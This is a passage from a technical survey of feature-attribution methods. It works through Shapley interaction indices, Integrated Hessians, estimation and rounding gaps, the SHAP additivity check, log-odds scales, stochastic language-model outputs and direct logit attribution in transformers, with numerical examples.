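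Single features keep their ordinary Shapley values, 1/3 each. The six entries sum to 1 + 1.5 = 2.5, so the residual is −1.5. *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) explains that the single-feature entries always sum to the total, so the list can be complete only if the pair entries sum to zero. The index is a reasonable measure of how much one feature changes another's contribution, averaged over contexts, but it is not a share of the output. Adding it to the Shapley values counts the same interaction several times.

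### Three complete alternatives

Dhamdhere and colleagues designed the Shapley-Taylor index to restore completeness. Groups smaller than k receive only their own interaction term, while groups of size k also receive shares of the terms of larger groups. The shares are again based on random orderings, but each larger group's term goes jointly to its last k members to enter, rather than to the last one alone. In the product, each of the three pairs comes last in a third of the orderings, so each pair gets 1/3, the singles get 0, and the sum is 1.

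Dhamdhere and colleagues prove that this is the only index that satisfies the interaction versions of the four Shapley axioms and a fifth axiom, that larger interactions are not passed down to groups smaller than k. They acknowledge that an entry of 1/3 for a pair may come from a real pairwise interaction or from part of a larger one, and that only a longer explanation with a higher k can distinguish the two.

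Bordt and von Luxburg (2023), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, keep the Shapley interaction index for the largest groups and correct the smaller ones. In their n-Shapley values (where n is the order, written k here), order 2 leaves each pair's index unchanged and subtracts half of it from each of its two members. For the product, a single feature gets

1/3 − ½·(½ + ½) = −1/6

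and the sum is 3·½ − 3·(1/6) = 1. Higher orders repeat the correction with coefficients known as Bernoulli numbers, which keep the sum exact at every order. At order 3, the triple gets 1 and the corrections bring all the singles and pairs to 0.

The −1/6 offsets the pair terms, which sum to 1.5 although the total is only 1. Its negative sign is easy to misread, because adding a feature never lowers this model's output.

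Tsai and colleagues define the Faith-Shap index by regression. They choose its entries so that, for every subset S, the entries of all groups inside S sum to approximately v(S). The fit minimises weighted squared error, where a subset of s features out of n has a weight proportional to 1/[C(n,s)·s·(n − s)], and C(n,s) is the number of subsets of that size. The fit must be exact for the empty set and the full set, which makes the index complete. At order 1 the solution is the Shapley value. Tsai and colleagues prove that Faith-Shap is the only index from this regression family that satisfies the interaction versions of the four Shapley axioms.

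For the product of three features, Faith-Shap gives the same order-2 entries as n-Shapley values, −1/6 for each single feature and 1/2 for each pair. The two methods differ for the product of four features, where Faith-Shap gives −1/5 for each single feature and 3/10 for each pair, while n-Shapley values are −1/4 and 1/3. Shapley-Taylor gives 0 and 1/6. For each method, the four single-feature entries and six pair entries sum to 1.

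### Integrated Hessians

Path methods have an interaction version too. The Integrated Gradients share of feature i is itself a function of the input, so Janizek and colleagues apply Integrated Gradients to it a second time and ask how much feature j contributes to the share of feature i. For two different features, their Integrated Hessians are

Γij = (xi − x′i)·(xj − x′j) · ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ · ∂²f/∂xi∂xj(x′ + αβ·(x − x′)) dα dβ

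A feature's own entry Γii is its Integrated Gradients share minus its entries with all other features. The n² entries therefore sum to the total. In the product of three features, each entry is 1/9. Each pair appears twice, as Γij and Γji, so it contributes 2/9. The sum is 3·(1/9) + 3·(2/9) = 1.

Janizek and colleagues show the benefit with a network that computes exclusive or, whose output is high when exactly one of two inputs is on. The output is the same with both inputs on as with both off, and Integrated Gradients gives identical attributions in the two cases, but Integrated Hessians gives a negative interaction when both are on. The same happens in the college admissions example, g + d − 2·g·d at (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients attributes 0 to both gender and department, while Integrated Hessians attributes 1/2 to each and −1 to their interaction.

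Those numbers also show a weakness. The actual interaction terms are 1, 1 and −2, so half of the pair's term has moved into the single entries. Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, call this leakage and calculate it for x1 + x1·x2². At (1, 1), x2 gets its own entry of 4/9 although it has no effect without x1. Janizek and colleagues call Γii the main effect of feature i, but that reading is only safe when feature i doesn't interact with any other feature.

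To avoid the leak, Baniecki and colleagues keep feature i present throughout and treat its attribution as the value of a game whose players are the other features. The Shapley value of j in this game is j's effect on the attribution of i, and i's own entry is its attribution when all other features are masked. When the method is applied to Shapley values, the effects of i on j and of j on i sum to the pair's order-2 Shapley-Taylor entry. When it is applied to Integrated Gradients, the two effects can differ. For x1·x2², x2 adds 1/3 to the attribution of x1, and x1 adds 2/3 to that of x2.

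Baniecki and colleagues also prove that the complete order-2 indices determine the ordinary Shapley values. A feature's own entry plus half of each of its pair entries equals its Shapley value, as in −1/6 + ½·(½ + ½) = 1/3. A complete pairwise list therefore adds detail without changing the Shapley values.

The second derivatives of a ReLU network are zero wherever they exist, so Janizek and colleagues replace each ReLU with a smooth curve, SoftPlus, without retraining. The entries then sum to the smoothed network's total, and any difference between that total and the original network's remains as a residual.

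### An exact sum or a close fit

The table compares the order-2 results for x1·x2·x3. The squared error is calculated over all eight subsets of features by adding up the entries of the groups inside each subset, subtracting the true output, and squaring the difference.

| Index | Each single | Each pair | Sum | Squared error | Where larger interactions go |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2.5 | 6.67 | singles and pairs, counted repeatedly |
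| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.33 | pairs only |
| n-Shapley | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.17 | pairs, offset in the singles |
| Faith-Shap | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.17 | singles and pairs, by regression |
| Integrated Hessians | 1/9 | 2/9 | 1 | 0.63 | singles and pairs |
| Faith-Banzhaf | −1/4 | 1/2 | 0.75 | 0.125 | singles, pairs and a residual |

Faith-Banzhaf, which Tsai and colleagues also describe, weights all subsets equally and does not require an exact match on any of them. Its fit includes a constant of 1/8, so it predicts 1/8 for the empty set and 7/8 for the full set. This leaves a residual of 1/4, but no other description using only singles and pairs has a smaller squared error. Requiring an exact sum raises the error by a third, to 0.17. Four of the six indices are complete, yet their errors differ by a factor of almost four, so an exact sum does not measure how well the entries describe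 the model on other subsets.

To account for one applicant's score, a user needs entries that sum to it, but predicting the score with some features missing requires a good fit. Tsai and colleagues criticise Shapley-Taylor for favouring the largest groups at the expense of smaller ones, and the fits in the table support this criticism. However, a Shapley-Taylor single at order 2 is simply the effect of adding that feature alone to the baseline, while the −1/6 of Faith-Shap has no meaning apart from the other entries.

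Chang, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Rethinking Shapley Value for Negative Interactions in Non-Convex Games*, give up the exact sum for a different reason. They rewrite the Shapley value as a feature's effect alone plus a weighted sum of its pairwise interactions in all contexts, and then drop the negative interactions. Their example has eight on-off features:

f = max(x1, x2, x3, 4·x4) + max(6·x5, 6·x6, 6·x7, 7·x8)

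With all eight features on, x8 has a Shapley value of 2.5 and x4 has 3.25, although x8 can contribute more. Its value is lower because it is partly redundant with the other features in its group, which are nearly as good. The new rule, which drops negative interactions, gives x8 a value of 7 and x4 a value of 4. But in a maximum, no interaction between two features is positive, so the rule leaves only the effects of adding each feature alone. These effects sum to 32, while the total is 11. Chang and colleagues accept this because they want to measure what a feature could contribute. They also warn that dropping negative interactions can misrepresent a variable's influence in tasks such as regression, where a fall in the output is meaningful.

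### The link to generalized additive models

The conflict between sum and fit disappears if the model has no interactions above the chosen order. Bordt and von Luxburg extend the generalized additive model to order k, a sum of functions of at most k features each. They prove that for such a model, n-Shapley values, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap of order k are identical and recover its component functions. For example, for x1 + 2·x2·x3 at order 2, all three give 1 for x1, 2 for the pair x2, x3 and 0 elsewhere.

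The proof holds for an interventional value function whatever the correlations in the data, but for a conditional value function it needs independent features. As a check, Bordt and von Luxburg trained an additive model without interactions on US travel data and computed its Shapley values with a standard approximation. For the feature they plotted, the values lay almost exactly on the model's curve.

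Any model can be written as a generalized additive model of high enough order. At the highest order, the n-Shapley values are the interaction terms, and each depends only on the values of the features in its group. In plots of ordinary Shapley values, people of the same age often get different values for age because each value includes part of age's interactions with other features. When Bordt and von Luxburg raised the order for a ten-feature income classifier, the scattered points for age moved closer to a single curve, and at order 10 they formed one.

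Enouen and Liu extend the result to conditional value functions and correlated features. Faith-Shap of order k succeeds exactly when the conditional game has no terms for groups of more than k features. They suggest checking whether a generalized additive model trained on the same data matches the original model's accuracy. If it does, they consider Shapley values generally trustworthy on that data.

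The check is useful but not conclusive. With correlated inputs, even an additive model can have interaction terms in the conditional game, as x1 + 3·x2 did. Equal accuracy also doesn't mean two models compute the same thing. Bordt and von Luxburg found that nearest-neighbour classifiers had very strong interactions but tended to be less accurate than additive models. Fitting the additive model to the original model's predictions, which Enouen and Liu also propose, avoids this second problem.

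### Merging features that interact

Archipelago, the method in *How does this interaction affect me?*, keeps the explanation additive by assigning values to groups of features. It finds the features that interact, merges them into groups that don't overlap, and reports how much the output changes when each whole group is added to the baseline. For the product of three features, all three form one group with a value of 1.

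To find the groups, the method tests each pair of features in only two contexts, with all other features at the baseline and with all others at their final values. It then averages the squares of the two interactions. This takes on the order of n² model runs instead of 2^n. To find larger interactions, the method merges interacting pairs that share a feature. It assumes that no interaction of more than three features depends on a mixture of baseline and final values.

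The residual is the sum of all interaction terms that cross from one group to another. In the paper's examples, the groups come from only the three strongest pairs in a sentence or the five strongest in an image, so weaker interactions can leave a residual. Merging all features that interact would remove it, but a chain of pairs such as x1·x2 + x2·x3 + x3·x4 would then put all four features into one group. The sum would be exact, but the explanation would contain only the total.

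The paper's main objection to interaction indices is that they measure how far a joint effect departs from the sum of the separate effects, rather than the joint effect itself. Suppose a review contains "bad" and "awful", and each word lowers the sentiment score. Together they lower it by less than the sum of their separate effects, so their interaction term is positive. A reader who sees a positive number for two negative words may well conclude that the method has failed. Archipelago instead reports the pair's joint effect, which is negative.

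In a test on the language model BERT, the paper correlated each method's phrase scores with human sentiment labels, using the highest and lowest 10% of the method's scores. The correlation was 0.836 for Archipelago, 0.286 for Shapley-Taylor, 0.128 for Integrated Hessians and −0.018 for the Shapley interaction index. The human labels describe the sentiment of a whole phrase, which is also what Archipelago estimates. The other methods' low correlations show that interaction terms are a poor substitute for phrase scores, but not that the terms are wrong.

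### How often explanations contain interactions

Gosiewska and Biecek (2020), in *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations*, tried to measure how common the problem is. Their method, iBreakDown, adds features to the explanation one at a time and records how the average prediction changes, so the contributions always sum to the total. To set the order, it first computes the effect of every feature and the interaction of every pair, then sorts them by size. If it reaches a strong interaction before adding either feature in the pair, it adds both together and reports one number for them. That number also includes each feature's individual effect, and Gosiewska and Biecek leave separating these effects from the interaction to future work.

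In one example, a model of survival on the Titanic gives a two-year-old boy in second class a 96% chance of surviving. If class enters the explanation before age, class lowers his chance by 7 percentage points and age raises it by 81. If age enters first, age adds 27 points and class adds 48. The effect of class changes sign, so neither order gives a reliable account of it. iBreakDown reports a single joint contribution of 53.5 points for age and class.

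The benchmark covered 28 classification datasets and four models for each: a random forest and three boosted tree models with trees of depth 1, 2 and 3. With 50 explanations per model and dataset, there were 5,600 in all. Gosiewska and Biecek report that about 71% contained interactions. Their published counts don't support this figure. Added up, they give 2,036 explanations with at least one interaction, or 36%:

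| Model | Explanations with an interaction, out of 1,400 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, depth 1 | 205 | 15% |
| Boosted trees, depth 2 | 466 | 33% |
| Boosted trees, depth 3 | 650 | 46% |
| Random forest | 715 | 51% |

The only figure near 71% comes from counting combinations of model and dataset. At least one of the 50 explanations contained an interaction in 82 of the 112 combinations (73%).

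The top row is a problem for the method because trees of depth 1 each split on a single feature, so their sum is an additive model. Gosiewska and Biecek attribute these detections to correlations in the data, which would follow from the conditional averages in their formulas. But their algorithm appears to use the interventional rule, setting a feature to its final value in every row and averaging the predictions. Under that rule, an additive model has no interactions, however correlated its inputs are. The output scale is another possible cause, since boosted classifiers usually add up log-odds, and converting the sum into a probability creates interactions. In either case, the benchmark shows that interactions are common in tree models but doesn't give a precise rate.

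### Estimating interactions in large models

The number of interaction terms grows quickly with the order of interaction. For 1,000 features there are 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. Janizek and colleagues estimated that even a sampled version of the Shapley interaction index would take 1,000 hours on 1,000 inputs with 500 features each. In their comparison, Integrated Hessians was slower than the other methods with few features but scaled better, because graphics processors can compute many second derivatives in parallel.

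Interactions can also be hard to estimate precisely. Bordt and von Luxburg tested estimates on a checkerboard function, whose output depends on a single interaction among a chosen number of features. With enough samples, they could recover a three-way interaction precisely. They could reliably detect a seven-way interaction, but couldn't measure it precisely with a reasonable number of samples. Too few samples also produced false lower-order interactions, which a user could mistake for real ones.

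Recent algorithms save model runs by first learning an approximation of v. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, present one called ProxySHAP, which works as follows:

1. Run the model on a limited number of random subsets of features.
2. Train boosted trees to predict the model's output from which features are present.
3. Calculate the interactions of the trees exactly.
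4. Where it helps, use the trees' errors on the sampled subsets to correct the result.

The third step takes little computation because trees have a simple structure. An input reaches a given leaf only if certain features are present and others are absent, and a formula gives each leaf's contribution to any interaction. Features that never occur on the same path from root to leaf do not interact in that tree. Computing one interaction takes time proportional to the number of nodes. An earlier proxy method, ProxySPEX, also fits trees but converts them into Fourier coefficients, which can require computation that grows as 4^d for trees of depth d. It therefore has to discard some coefficients, which lowers its accuracy.

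Thies and colleagues tested ProxySHAP on 54 datasets of tables, text, images, graphs and image-text pairs, some with thousands of features. They report that its mean squared error was lower, often by orders of magnitude, than that of the previous best methods, which were ProxySPEX for few model runs and KernelSHAP-IQ, a regression method, for many. One explanation of how an image-text model matches a picture to a caption took 2,048 model runs.

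Without the correction in the fourth step, ProxySHAP returns the interactions of the trees, which may differ from those of the model. With it, the estimate is exact once the sample includes every subset, but with fewer runs the correction can add more noise than it removes. For Shapley interactions of order k ≥ 2, Thies and colleagues bound the correction's variance by a quantity proportional to n^(k−1)/m, where n is the number of features and m is the number of sampled subsets. With 1,000 features, keeping this bound small would require m to be well above 1,000 for pairs and well above a million for triples. They recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 features. In medium-sized problems, it helped with higher-order interactions only above 10,000 model runs.

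The trees also affect completeness. If a user chooses a complete index and skips the correction, the index's entries sum to the trees' output with all features present minus their output with none. This sum equals the same difference for the model only if the trees have the same error in both cases.

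## Gaps caused by estimation, output scale and randomness

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values are complete in theory, meaning that their shares sum to the total however strongly the features interact. If the computed shares don't, interaction alone can't be the cause. The approximation may be too coarse, the user may be comparing the sum with the wrong output, or the model may give different outputs for the same input. It is also a common mistake to treat a correct sum as evidence that the individual shares are right, because some estimators produce the right sum by construction even when the shares are wrong.

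### Too few integration steps

In practice, a computer replaces the integral in Integrated Gradients with an average of gradients at m points along the line. For f = x1²·x2 from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the exact shares are 2/3 and 1/3. Taking the gradient at the end of each of m equal steps gives:

| Steps | x1 | x2 | Sum | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.938 | 0.469 | 1.406 | −0.406 |
| 8 | 0.797 | 0.398 | 1.195 | −0.195 |
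| 16 | 0.730 | 0.365 | 1.096 | −0.096 |
| 64 | 0.682 | 0.341 | 1.024 | −0.024 |

Doubling the number of steps roughly halves the residual. This fits a standard bound in *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026), which limits the error of the sum to at most L·d²/(2m), where m is the number of steps, d is the length of the line and L is the fastest rate at which the gradient changes along it. Taking each gradient in the middle of its step also reduces the residual, to 0.016 with 4 steps.

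Increasing the number of steps is therefore a simple test for integration error. That error shrinks towards zero as steps are added, while the residual that an interaction leaves in one-at-a-time effects stays the same, because those effects involve no integral. If the residual of Integrated Gradients doesn't shrink, the model probably has jumps. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026), a paper on bank stress tests, notes that forecasting systems often sort balances and loan attributes into discrete buckets. Where the output changes only at the edge of a bucket, the gradient is zero almost everywhere, so adding steps won't recover the change.

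The number of steps in use varies widely. *Non-Uniform Interpolation in Integrated Gradients for Low-Latency Explainable-AI* (2023) gives 200 to 1,000 as typical. For a language model, *XU-RS* (2026) used 512 points for each of 123 reference inputs and 2,048 for each of five others. In *GNN-VIEW*, Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues (2026) use only 4 by default to keep their tool for inspecting weather models fast. On the 50 predictions where their model was most wrong, 4 steps recovered a median of 96% of the total. The gap sometimes exceeded the 5% limit proposed by Sundararajan and colleagues, so Lucatelli and colleagues recommend 8 steps on a computer with a graphics processor. For a precipitation forecast during Hurricane Laura, 4 steps recovered 98.8% of the total and 64 steps recovered 99.99%, and the attributions were very similar.

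A method that estimates more quantities has more sources of numerical error. On real gene-activity data with 6,941 features, Michiels and colleagues found that the median gap was about 20 times as large for their Causal Integrated Gradients as for ordinary Integrated Gradients. The causal method must also estimate how the unexplained part of each feature changes along the line, and on real data this part includes the fitted causal model's errors.

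A small gap does not guarantee accurate shares, because errors in different features can cancel. For f = x1 + x1² − x2², again from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the exact shares are 2 and −1. A single gradient at the endpoint gives 3 and −2, which also sum to the total of 1. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* shows a milder version of this in a real network, dividing its output among 16,384 routes from input to output.

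In this 2026 paper's test on 1,012 images of the digit 3, the sum was within 1% of the total even at the fewest steps tested. The list of the most important routes needed more steps to stabilize. By 64 steps, it overlapped by more than 90% with the 512-step list on the vast majority of images.

Some models allow attributions to be calculated exactly. Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs*, replace each ReLU in a graph network with z + θ·z², with θ learned. The output is then a polynomial in the inputs, and its degree at most doubles with each block of the network. With four blocks, the derivative along the line from baseline to input has degree 15 or less. Gauss-Legendre quadrature, a rule that chooses both the points and their weights, needs only 8 points to integrate such a polynomial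 exactly, apart from rounding error. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on four datasets and rose on a fifth. The guarantee doesn't cover networks with ReLUs or attention, or explanations of probabilities.

### Estimators that always give the right sum

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced with SHAP, estimates Shapley values by regression. It runs the model on a sample of subsets and fits shares whose sum over each sampled subset S is close to v(S) − v(∅). It also requires the shares of all features to sum to the total. One way to impose this is to fit all the shares but one and give the last feature the remainder.

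In the running example, x1 + 2·x2·x3 at (1, 1, 1), suppose the sample contains only the subsets {x1} and {x2}. Their values are 1 and 0, so the regression gives x1 a share of 1 and x2 a share of 0. The constraint then gives x3 the remaining 2. These shares sum to exactly 3, but the true Shapley values are 1, 1 and 1. Adding the complements of the two subsets, {x2, x3} and {x1, x3}, to the sample happens to correct the shares here and leaves the sum at 3.

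Estimates from randomly sampled orderings also always have the right sum, because the contributions within each ordering telescope. With 100 random orderings in this example, the estimated share of x2 has a standard error of 0.1, and any error in it comes with an equal and opposite error in the share of x3. If the estimator instead draws separate orderings for each feature, the errors no longer cancel and can produce a gap, which at least makes the sampling error visible.

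*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) describes estimators that work with any model as flexible but stochastic. Users can check the precision of these estimators by repeating the calculation with new random samples and comparing the individual shares, but not by checking the sum of the shares.

### The additivity check in the SHAP library

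For tree models, the SHAP library has a faster method that exploits the structure of the trees. According to SHAP's documentation, the library checks by default that the shares plus the expected output equal the model's output. The check currently covers only the margin, which is the raw output before any conversion into a probability. Since the tree method is exact under its stated assumptions, a failure usually points to a mismatch or a bug. The documentation and SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) point to several causes of a failed check or a mismatched sum:

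- The user compares different outputs. For a classifier built with XGBoost, a popular library for boosted trees, the shares sum to log-odds by default, while the model's `predict_proba` function returns probabilities.
- The shares and the predictions come from different rows, or from the same rows in a different order.
- A neural network is still in training mode, where dropout switches off random units and batch normalisation depends on the other examples in the batch.
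- The explainer handles a constant incorrectly. A release in May 2026 fixed wrong offsets for XGBoost models with several classes on graphics processors.
- The explainer and the model round numbers differently.
- The check itself is at fault. Its developers loosened a tolerance that was too tight in 2019 and fixed a similar problem in 2025, along with an integer overflow.

Rounding can cause a surprisingly large gap. tidypredict's *float precision* page explains that when software converts a tree model into other code, a value very close to a split may go left with 32-bit numbers and right with 64-bit numbers. The two calculations then end in different leaves, whose outputs may be far apart.

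Users can switch the check off, but the pattern of gaps is worth examining first. The same gap in every row suggests a missing constant, while large gaps in a few rows suggest those rows took different branches.

As with any complete method, a correct sum doesn't rule out interactions. One SHAP tutorial trains a tree to output 1 when two binary inputs are both on, and 0 otherwise. The average output is 0.25, so when both inputs are on, each gets a Shapley value of 0.375. The library also offers a faster approximation that follows a single ordering of the features. If the tree splits on x1 first, the expected output rises from 0.25 to 0.5 and then to 1, so x1 gets 0.25 and x2 gets 0.5. These values also have the correct sum, but they favour the lower split, a bias the documentation warns about.

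For neural networks, DeepExplainer extends DeepLIFT by averaging over a background sample. SHAP's documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 examples and gives the error in the expected output as roughly 1/√N for N examples. This error doesn't create a gap between the sum of the attributions and the total they are meant to match, because that total is the output minus the average output over the same sample. If the sample is unrepresentative, the total can be wrong even when the attributions sum to it exactly.

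### Log-odds and probabilities

Many classifiers add up evidence in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and then convert the total into a probability p. Suppose the log-odds start at 0 and two features each add 1. The model is additive in log-odds, and the total is 2. The probability rises from 0.500 to 0.731 with either feature alone and to 0.881 with both. The separate effects are 0.231 each and sum to 0.462, but the two features together raise the probability by 0.381, so the pair has an interaction term of −0.081 on the probability scale.

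The sign of this term depends on where the features start:

| Starting log-odds | Start p | One feature | Both features | Sum of separate effects | Total | Interaction term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.119 | 0.269 | 0.500 | 0.299 | 0.381 | +0.081 |
| −1 | 0.269 | 0.500 | 0.731 | 0.462 | 0.462 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.731 | 0.881 | 0.462 | 0.381 | −0.081 |

The two features have the same effect on the log-odds in every row. They seem to reinforce each other when the starting probability is low and to substitute for each other when it is 0.5, because the curve that converts log-odds into probabilities is steepest in the middle.

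Features can also be additive in probability but interact in log-odds. For example, two features might each raise a probability from 0.5 to 0.7 alone, and to 0.9 together. In log-odds, each feature alone adds 0.85 and both together add 2.20, which leaves an interaction term of 0.50.

Recalculating the effects on the other scale shows whether an interaction comes from the conversion, but changing the scale cannot remove every interaction. An increasing transformation, such as the one from log-odds to probability, never changes the order of two outputs. In the college admissions example, the effect of gender changes sign once the department is known. It still changes sign after any increasing transformation, so no such transformation makes the features additive.

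Shapley values and Integrated Gradients are complete in both log-odds and probability, but the total they divide is different on each scale. In the last row of the table, each feature's Shapley value is 1 in log-odds and 0.190 in probability. A user can't convert the shares separately, because converting each log-odds share of 1 to a probability gives 0.731, and the two results add up to 1.46. The conversion is correct only when applied to the sum of the baseline log-odds and all the shares.

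When the baseline output is an average, averaging log-odds and then converting to a probability can give a different result from averaging the probabilities. If two background cases have log-odds of −2 and 4, their average is 1, which converts to a probability of 0.731, but the average of their two probabilities is 0.551.

With the interventional value function, the SHAP library can explain a tree model's probabilities directly, which is useful when a decision depends on a probability threshold. Log-odds are more useful for studying how a model combines evidence, if the model adds evidence on that scale. A report of an interaction is incomplete unless it states the scale used.

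### Models that give different answers each time

A language model usually chooses each word at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce different answers. This affects Shapley values because their calculation uses each subset's value more than once. In *llmSHAP*, Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) analyse how the Shapley axioms are affected when the model generates a new answer each time a subset's value is needed.

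The telescoping proof of completeness assumes that v(S) is the same each time it appears. Two fresh answers to the same prompt may have different values, and then the terms don't cancel. Suppose the output is 0 with no features, 0.5 with x2 alone and 1 with both. With x1 alone, it is 0.6 on one run and 0.4 on another, with an average of 0.5. If the calculation for x1 uses 0.6 and the one for x2 uses 0.4, the shares are

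φ1 = ½·(0.6 − 0) + ½·(1 − 0.5) = 0.55

φ2 = ½·(0.5 − 0) + ½·(1 − 0.4) = 0.55

They sum to 1.1, which leaves a residual of −0.1, although the features are additive on average.

Caching fixes this by storing the model's first answer for each subset and reusing it. Every subset then has a single value, so the usual proof applies. Caching also reduces the model runs needed for ten features from 10,240 to 1,024. But the shares still depend on which random answer is stored. In the example, storing 0.6 gives shares of 0.55 and 0.45, while storing 0.4 gives 0.45 and 0.55. Both pairs sum to 1, but neither matches the average shares of 0.5 and 0.5. Naudot and colleagues warn that caching can make the model look less random than it is in use.

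Averaging several fresh answers at each step makes the shares more stable, but the sum is still not exact because the averages differ from one another. Averaging several answers once for each subset and storing the result combines the two remedies. This gives an exact sum and less noise, but requires several runs per subset.

Naudot and colleagues compare four variants:

| Variant | Complete | Symmetry | Null player |
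|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, fresh answers | no | yes | yes |
| Shapley, cached answers | yes | yes | yes |
| Shapley within a sliding window | no | no | yes |
| Removing one feature at a time | no | yes | yes |

Naudot and colleagues point out that the axioms in the last two columns apply only if the measured values meet their conditions. For example, a feature that the model ignores gets zero if adding it never changes the measured output. With random answers, the output will usually change, so the feature can get a non-zero share even with caching.

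The sliding window loses completeness because of how it calculates attributions, not because of randomness. It calculates Shapley values for a few neighbouring features at a time while keeping all the others present, then averages each feature's values over the windows that contain it. With windows of two features, the running example gives 1, 1.5 and 1, which sum to 3.5 instead of 3. Naudot and colleagues prove that completeness fails using a four-player game with a total of 2, for which they calculate a sum of 1.25. Their calculation leaves out the players outside each window, although their algorithm keeps them present. Including those players gives 3.25, which also differs from 2.

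In the experiment, the language model GPT-4.1 mini suggested a diagnosis from a list of symptoms, and each symptom was a feature. The value of a subset was how similar in meaning its answer was to the answer for the full list. As the number of symptoms varied, the cached shares agreed most consistently with those from fresh answers, while the effects of removing one symptom at a time fluctuated more. The experiment measured agreement and running time, but not the residual, so it doesn't show how large the gap is in practice.

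Repeating the whole calculation with newly sampled answers can distinguish noise from interaction. Across runs, the residual of the full Shapley calculation varies around zero. The residual from removing one feature at a time also varies, but usually around a nonzero value if the features interact.

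## Splitting a transformer's output among its components

A transformer's components interact, as input features do, but unlike features, their contributions are added together just before the output. A researcher can therefore calculate each component's share from a single run of the model, without switching any components off.

### From the residual stream to the logits

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe its components as reading from and writing to a running sum, the residual stream. At each position in the text, the stream starts as the token's embedding, a vector that represents the token. Each attention head and MLP layer then reads the stream, computes a new vector and adds it. After the last layer, the stream is

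r = e + Σ over components of c

where e is the embedding and each c is the vector that one component added.

To predict the next token, the model first normalizes r, which brings large and small vectors to the same scale. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each entry by a learned gain and adds a learned bias. RMSNorm, which models such as Llama 2 use, doesn't subtract the mean, and it divides by the root mean square (the square root of the average squared entry). The unembedding matrix then turns the normalized vector into logits, one score for each possible next token, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities.

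The unembedding is linear, and so is the normalization except for its division step. That step makes the components interact in the logits because the divisor depends on all of them.

### Direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution treats the divisor as a constant, frozen at the value σ that it had when the model ran. For RMSNorm with gain γ, and with w for the target token's column of the unembedding matrix,

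logit = (r ⊙ γ)·w / σ = Σ over c of (c ⊙ γ)·w / σ

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and the embedding counts as one of the components. Each term on the right is a component's share. The shares sum exactly to the logit because σ is the number the model itself divided by.

With LayerNorm, one also subtracts each component's mean, and the learned bias β adds a constant β·w that belongs to no component. An empty residual stream would produce this constant, so β·w is the baseline output, and the total to split among the components is the logit minus β·w. Biases inside the attention and MLP layers must either have their own entries or be counted with the layer that adds them.

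*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), a study of how models pick up a task from examples in the prompt, splits the difference between the logits of two answer labels among a model's components. The sum of the components' contributions closely matched the model's actual logit difference, with a mean error of 0.045 in a Qwen model and 0.048 in SmolLM3. The two quantities are mathematically equal, so the errors probably come from rounding.

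A component that adds 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, but it still gets a share of 5 when a single logit is split among components. Using the difference between two logits avoids this problem, as does subtracting the average logit over the vocabulary from each logit.

*Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) shows how much the choice of total matters in GPT-2, whose raw logits are around −100. When the raw logit was divided among the input tokens using AttnLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for transformers, the shares had a negative sum in 99.5% of examples. The paper also tested the token rankings by deleting tokens, which should lower the target's probability faster if the highest-ranked tokens go first. The rankings passed for only 6% of texts with the raw logit, but for 99% with the average logit subtracted. AttnLRP's shares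 add up to whichever total is divided, so their sum can't show whether that total was a good choice.

### What the frozen scale leaves out

Suppose two components write (3, 0) and (0, 4), the normalization is RMSNorm with no gain, and the logit is the first coordinate of the result. The stream is (3, 4), its root mean square is √12.5 ≈ 3.54, and the logit is 3/3.54 ≈ 0.849. An empty stream gives a logit of 0, so the total to split between the two components is also 0.849.

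| Method | First component | Second component | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct logit attribution | 0.849 | 0 | 0.849 |
| Removing each alone | 0.849 | −0.566 | 0.283 |
| Adding each alone | 1.414 | 0 | 1.414 |
| Shapley value | 1.131 | −0.283 | 0.849 |
| Gradient times input, scale not frozen | 0.543 | −0.543 | 0 |

The second component writes nothing to the first coordinate, so its direct share is zero. But it increases the stream's root mean square, which is the divisor. Without it, the root mean square falls to 2.12 and the logit rises to 1.414. Direct logit attribution and the Shapley value are both complete here, but they assign different values to both components. Gradient times input sums to zero because scaling up the whole stream doesn't change the normalized vector.

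*Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) calls the frozen scale an approximation. That term fits the components' effects better than it fits the sum of their contributions, which is exact once the biases are included.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured how far each attention head's share in GPT-2 Small diverges from its direct-path effect, which is the head's effect on the output with all later components held fixed. To find this effect, they subtracted the head's output from the final stream, recomputed the scale and recorded the change in the correct token's logit. They used 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens.

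Their error measure is the average absolute difference between the two numbers, divided by the average size of the direct-path effect. It was 49% (95% confidence interval: 30% to 66%). It is 40% in the two-component example, where nothing comes after the two components, so the direct-path effects are the same as the removal effects.

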